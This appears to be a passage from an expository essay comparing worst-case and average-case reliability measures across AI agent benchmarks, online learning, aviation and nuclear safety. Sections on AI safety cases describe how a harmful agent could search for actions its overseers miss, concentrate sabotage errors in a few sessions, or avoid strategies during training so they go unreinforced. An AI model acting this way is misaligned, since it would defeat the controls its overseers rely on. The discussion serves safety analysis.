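Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst runs are easier to forecast. In two simple test settings, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by factors of about 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical reduction for one small model was about threefold. They also mention that extrapolation avoids the need to cause many failures deliberately, as importance sampling does, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

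### Agents that must succeed every time

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a database, often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Testers usually report its average success rate. A stricter score, written pass^k, counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it on all $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability of eight successes in a row is

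$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

Pass@k counts a task as a success if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. For an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is about 43%. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, and pass^k suits tasks where every attempt has consequences.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always completes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%, but if it has a 90% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 is 43%. Any other mix with the same average falls in between. As $k$ grows, the score approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails. This share combines a worst case over the agent's random choices with an average over tasks.

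Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. This is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs, the measure also tends to be slightly too high, since a task on which the agent has an even chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than 0.

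Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but consistency remained low for all the models. An overall reliability score, which also covered how well agents handled changed conditions and predicted their own failures, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some aspects improved more, as recent models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules. Rewording the instructions still affected many models, although most coped well with technical faults such as an unresponsive tool.

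Rabanser and colleagues tested models on only two sets of tasks and connected the models to tools in one way for each set. They left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but serious violations.

Reporting an agent's worst run is a direct way to look for serious failures. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. They repeated the task with different random faults and scored each submission from 0 to 1. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average, but its worst score was 0. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. An agent's lowest score can only fall or stay the same as testers add runs, so comparing worst scores is fair only if every agent has the same number of runs.

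## Conditions under which each measure is argued to fit

People usually recommend one measure over the other because of some feature of the situation. They favour the worst case when someone is attacking the system, when the likelihood of each input is unknown, when a single failure could do permanent harm, or when many parts must all work. Each of these arguments has exceptions, and the industries with the longest experience of rare disasters use both measures.

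### Attackers and bad luck

A system may fail because someone looked for an input that breaks it, or because it happened to receive one. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a billion. If inputs arrive at random, a million uses have about a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. If an attacker knows which input it is, the program can fail on its first use. The rarity of bad inputs therefore matters when inputs are random, but an attacker needs only one that they can find. A hash table that is fast on average can therefore still be a weak point in a public web server.

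Incomplete protection is also much less useful against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful plans. If people submit harmful plans only by accident, the reviewer stops nearly all of them. But someone who wants to do harm and can predict the reviewer's decisions will submit a plan from the other 1%.

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should ask how common harmful models are among those that training might produce, but should judge any particular harmful model by the worst it could do. Training searches a huge space of possible models for one that scores well, not for one that is harmful, so if half the models it might produce are safe, developers have roughly an even chance of getting a safe one. A harmful model that is already running, however, may search for actions that its overseers will miss. It could therefore find a disastrous action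 even if only a tiny share of its possible actions would be disastrous.

The main limit on this argument is that real attackers can't find every harmful input. A 128-bit encryption key has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, only one of which unlocks the message. An attacker who tried a trillion values a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Cryptographers therefore consider the worst that an attacker with realistic computing power could do, rather than the worst possible input.

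Ordinary users' inputs fall between an attacker's and random ones. These users don't want the system to fail, but what they want from it can lead them to unusual inputs. Suppose a shop with 10,000 products lists one at a hundredth of its proper price. A customer who picks a product at random has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it, but customers who sort by price may see it at once.

Some safety analyses exclude attackers. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training firm, lists gusts, icing and bird strikes among the outside events that an aircraft safety assessment covers, but excludes sabotage. A probability per flight hour suits bird strikes, but it suits sabotage less well because a saboteur can choose which flight to target.

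### Assuming the worst as a way of working

People sometimes also assume the worst regardless of how likely it is. A cryptographer who designs a private messaging system assumes that someone is reading every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Some researchers who look for ways to train AI systems similarly reject a method if they can think of any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. Finding such a story is often easier than predicting how the method would behave in practice, but they may reject a method that would have worked.

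Another reason to prepare for worse cases is that effort may do more good there. Suppose a project's probability of success $p$ follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people make progress on it. Extra progress then raises $p$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. By this argument, someone who expects the project to succeed should prepare for circumstances worse than they expect, but someone who expects it to fail should prepare for better ones. The argument also doesn't account for other people's work. If most people already work on the cases with even odds, extra effort may do more good in a neglected case.

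Whether it is fair to object that a scenario is far-fetched depends on why someone is assuming the worst. The objection is irrelevant if an attacker is looking for such scenarios, or if the aim is a method that works in every case. It is fair if the claim was that bad outcomes are common, and it can be settled by estimating how common they are.

### Whether anyone can justify the probabilities

An average-case value is only as reliable as its input distribution, which is why Henzinger trusted probabilities for network loads more than for the inputs to individual pieces of software. He noted that people who study network performance mostly work with averages, such as the average amount of traffic a network carries.

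A simple calculation supports the distinction. If each of 10,000 users is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, the number of active users averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. It is almost always between 900 and 1,100, which the operator can check by counting. A sorting routine's inputs do not average out in this way, because one program may call it a million times a day with lists that are already sorted, and the routine's author may never hear of that program.

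Even for networks, the calculation depends on users acting independently. If a news alert brings 5,000 of them online at once, the load is 133 standard deviations above its mean, which is practically impossible under the model. An operator can have good evidence of how load is distributed on ordinary days but almost none about its extremes.

Savage would have objected, since he held that people always have probabilities, whether or not they can defend them. A programmer who has no data on callers may still be confident that sorted lists are common, and it would be wasteful to ignore that. But the callers need not share that confidence, and they are the ones who suffer if it is misplaced.

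Regulators who lack good probabilities sometimes use neither measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks manufacturers to calculate the probability of many equipment failures, but its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says that calculating the probability of crew mistakes is not currently feasible. Manufacturers instead consult pilots and other specialists on whether the crew would recognise the problem and could deal with it without too much work. If so, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew will do this. If not, they have to change the task or the system.

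This is close to the opposite of a worst-case assumption, and it can go wrong. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to ask for clearer records of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. For cabin evacuation equipment, the FAA found the possible emergencies too varied to assign probabilities to, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

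In machine learning, assuming the worst case doesn't always help when no distribution can be justified. For example, an opponent who knows a deterministic program for predicting zeros and ones can choose a sequence that makes every prediction wrong. Some researchers conclude that most worst-case assumptions make machine-learning problems impossible to solve, and they expect assumptions based on experiments to be more useful.

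A common reply is to ask for low regret rather than good predictions. Suppose the program can consult ten forecasters. A standard method picks one at random for each prediction, favouring those with better records. If the sequence has $T$ digits, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln 10}$$

For 10,000 digits, the guarantee allows about 107 extra mistakes on any sequence. It does not assume a distribution over sequences, but it is of little use if all ten forecasters are bad.

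### When mistakes are small and correctable

The same kind of guarantee underlies an argument that some AI systems need only be good on average. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, take the argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defined a *low-stakes* setting in 2021 as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. It involves three quantities:

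- $\rho$ is the most that any one decision can cost.
- $k$ is the retraining delay, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results.
- $T$ is the total number of decisions.

An *aligned* system is one that does what its developers intend. If the developers have a perfect measure of how good each decision was, the argument is that continual retraining can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

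$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The derivation compares the two systems one decision at a time. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system chooses $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let $y_t$ be the system's actual choice and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. The total loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

The middle terms of the sum cancel because $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ equals $U_t(y_t)$. Both are the value when the system makes its own choices through step $t$ and aligned ones afterwards. This leaves the value of being aligned throughout minus the value of what the system did.

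Each difference is at most $\rho$, so the total can't exceed $\rho T$ even if the system never learns. Retraining lowers it. Suppose the developers adjust the system slightly after every decision, so that $k = 1$, and the loss is a convex function of the system's settings. If each adjustment is proportional to a step size $\eta$, a standard result limits the total loss to

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\,G^2\,T}{2}$$

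where $D$ is the distance from the initial settings to the best ones and $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Small steps make the left-hand term large, because the system takes a long time to reach good settings. Large steps make the right-hand term large, because the system overreacts to each decision. The best compromise is $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which gives a total of $DG\sqrt{T}$. The slope is larger when decisions can cost more, which is where $\rho$ comes in, and a longer delay gives mistakes more time to accumulate before anyone corrects them.

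The total loss therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. The bound on the loss per decision is $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The table takes $\rho = 1$ and $k = 10$ and ignores the constant factor in the bound. Its last column includes Buhl and colleagues' correction for an imperfect objective. If training still leaves mistakes in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the correction adds $\rho\varepsilon' T$ to the bound on the total loss. The column takes $\varepsilon' = 0.001$.

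| Decisions | Total loss, perfect objective | Loss per decision, perfect objective | Loss per decision, imperfect objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

If the objective is imperfect, the loss per decision never falls below 0.001, however long the system runs. Over only 100 decisions, the bound would be 100 even for a perfect objective, which is no better than assuming every decision goes as badly as possible.

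If the argument is right, developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to foresee every strange input. When the inputs change, the system does badly until the developers retrain it on the new ones, but its mistakes do little harm.

One weakness is that nobody has proved the bound for neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Supporters answer that the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find, and that experience with retraining is broadly consistent with the theory. A more serious worry is how to measure the quality of each decision. Even when low stakes remove the danger of a sudden disaster, a system could do great harm through thousands of small decisions if people can't tell which of them were bad.

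### A sealed data centre

Buhl and colleagues apply the argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a model of human judgement picks the winner. They continue this training while the agent works.

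One argument uses an average for the number of errors and a worst case for their effects. Its proponents don't know which errors training will miss, so they assume that each one does as much damage as possible. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take at least $Z$ bad actions in one session, more than the agent's error rate allows.

Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, the error rate is one in a thousand, and $Z$ is 10. If errors are independent, a session has ten or more errors about once in nine million sessions. But an agent could have the same average by making ten errors in one session out of ten and none in the others. By Markov's inequality, an agent with this average can't reach ten errors in more than one session out of ten. The average is therefore far less reassuring for an agent that can concentrate its errors in a few sessions. Buhl and colleagues require a limit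 that holds within each session, and warn that the argument fails if errors in separate sessions can add up.

They also write that developers couldn't yet make a strong case of this kind. For example, an agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knew how to rule this out.

### When one decision can cost everything

The low-stakes bound becomes useless when a single decision can be ruinous. Suppose a system makes a million decisions worth 1 unit each, so 1 million units are at stake, and any one decision could destroy them all. Then $\rho$ is 1 million. Even if the developers retrain the system after every decision, the bound is 1 million × 1 × 1,000, or a billion units. This is a thousand times the total at stake, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

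Retraining can't help after a disaster that ends the process, and a falling average loss isn't enough to prevent one. In the low-stakes argument, the average loss falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1% for $T = 10{,}000$ decisions. If each of those decisions carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all would be about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, because the chance of surviving a series of decisions is the product of the chances of surviving each.

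*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It requires the agent's total regret, not just its average regret, to go to zero as the number of decisions grows. This must hold in the worst case over environments and mentors, although the regret itself is an expected value. The value of the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe too, the goal becomes trivial, though the paper's bounds still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. The paper suggests that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

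When the probabilities are reliable, an expected value that assigns a very large negative value to disaster can be cautious enough, even when the harm is permanent. Harsanyi's traveller faced a permanent loss and still had good reason to fly if a crash was unlikely enough. The case for a pure worst-case rule is stronger when nobody can estimate the probability and there is an acceptable safe option. These conditions are close to what Rawls required.

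### Can learned systems have worst-case guarantees?

A powerful AI system that performs well on its training distribution could still do irreversible damage on rare or new inputs. Some researchers have therefore argued since 2018 that developers need worst-case guarantees against *malign* failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but towards a goal its developers didn't intend. These researchers hope to rule out such failures, but accept that *benign* failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, may be unavoidable in the worst case.

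The boundary between making a mistake and skilfully pursuing the wrong goal isn't always clear. A system can learn a slightly wrong account of what people want and then search for the plan that scores highest on that account.

There are three main ways to look for such a guarantee, and each has a known weakness. Developers can search for inputs that cause malign failures and train the system not to fail on them. But if finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, a year of searching finds 23 failures and a thousand years finds only 33. A system that encounters far more inputs in the world than in testing will eventually encounter some that cause the remaining failures.

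Developers could instead try to prove that no harmful input exists, but that requires a precise definition of harm, which nobody has. A human overseer can often recognise harm, but most proof methods need a definition that can be checked quickly and any number of times, and an overseer's judgement is slow and expensive.

The remaining approach is to examine how the system works inside. Its supporters reason that a system can behave competently only by using abilities that training exercised, so the mechanisms that produce a malign failure should leave traces when the system runs on ordinary data. Critics answer that no inspection method is guaranteed to reveal everything. Developers who keep removing the failures they find may be left with failures that inspection can't detect.

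Supporters of worst-case measures also argue that never deliberately causing a disaster may be an easy requirement to meet, in the sense that almost any useful system has a similar version that meets it. If so, proving that a system meets this requirement could take little more work than training it, whereas proving that it is always right would be hopeless.

Even image classifiers trained against attacks get about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong, which favours the sceptics about complete robustness. But misreading a photograph is a benign failure, so this evidence doesn't settle whether malign failures can be avoided.

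Buhl and colleagues suggest a way to extend part of their argument to high-stakes settings. A system could propose many actions and have them checked before it takes any, so that most mistakes would be harmless proposals. They think this would help keep the error rate steady, but that it wouldn't be enough where a few errors could be disastrous. They say they are far from confident in the idea.

### Many parts that all have to work

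A part that looks reliable by itself may not be reliable enough for a large system. If a service depends on twelve outside programs, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all of them are available only

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

of the time. For the whole service to be available 99% of the time, each program would need to be available about 99.92% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to unlikely threats. If a project faces 100 independent dangers with a 1% chance each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them occurs.

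This average-case calculation shows only that each part needs a stricter target, although people sometimes take it as a reason to analyse every part in the worst case. Worst-case analysis of every part could waste effort, because adding a second, independent copy of each program would make all twelve functions available 97% of the time without improving any single program.

The weak point here is the assumption that failures are independent. The service is available 95% of the time if the twelve programs always fail together, but only 40% of the time if their failures never overlap. For backups, the danger is instead that failures do overlap. A shared power supply can disable both copies at once, in which case the second copy provides no protection.

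### Aircraft

Aviation regulators began with something close to a worst-case rule, which required that no single fault cause a catastrophe. As aircraft gained more systems whose failure could be fatal, the FAA added probabilities in 1982. Its current guidance ties the permitted probability of a failure to how severe that failure would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
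|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

The lowest number comes from a limit for the whole aircraft. Regulators estimated that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each one to happen once in a billion flight hours.

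The old rule still applies, so designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, whatever its probability, and show that the result isn't catastrophic. If losing all hydraulic power would destroy an aircraft, a single pump that fails once in ten billion hours would meet the numerical target but break the rule. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours would satisfy both, since the chance that both fail in the same hour is also one in ten billion.

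The two designs have the same calculated risk, but the calculation is more believable for the pair. Tests and service records can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, but nobody can test a pump for ten billion hours. The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because such analyses are too uncertain. It allows exceptions to the single-failure rule, for example when a failure is so physically implausible that no one expects it ever to happen.

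Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. If a standby pump broke months ago, the aircraft is one failure from disaster even though everything appears normal. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), rules that took effect that September, states that hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents and that the earlier regulations didn't prevent designs vulnerable to them. Manufacturers must now limit the risk from any two failures that would be catastrophic together, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

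One accepted method requires that the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure can stay hidden be at most one in a thousand. If the standby pump fails once in 100,000 hours, someone must check it at least every 100 hours. The main pump may then fail about once in a million hours, and the risk of both failing together is about one in a billion per hour.

These targets cover only the failures that analysts can list. Complex software has too many possible states to test, and the FAA accepts a documented development process instead of asking for the probability of a design error. The process must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse.

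### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators also combine a fixed set of bad cases with probabilities. A US reactor design must withstand a list of *design-basis accidents*. In one of them, the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, outside power is lost, and one piece of safety equipment fails. For the usual types of reactor and fuel, the metal around the fuel must stay below about 1,200°C, regardless of how likely the accident is.

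*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often each combination of breakdowns and mistakes would damage a nuclear reactor's core. The first large American study of this kind, in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the total risk than a large pipe break. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The plant's designers had prepared for a far larger leak, but this smaller one was harder for the operators to understand.

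A fixed list also depends on where its limits are set. The Fukushima plant's original designers allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres. The operator later raised the figure to about 6 metres, but the 2011 tsunami was more than twice that height. It flooded most of the backup generators at the same time, so a calculation that treated their failures as independent would have been wrong too.

US regulators are reconsidering how much to rely on each method. Patel (2026) reported in July, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed 553 pages of changes to how it licenses reactors. In September, the commission described a broad overhaul that would remove requirements it considers outdated and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility based on estimates of risk.
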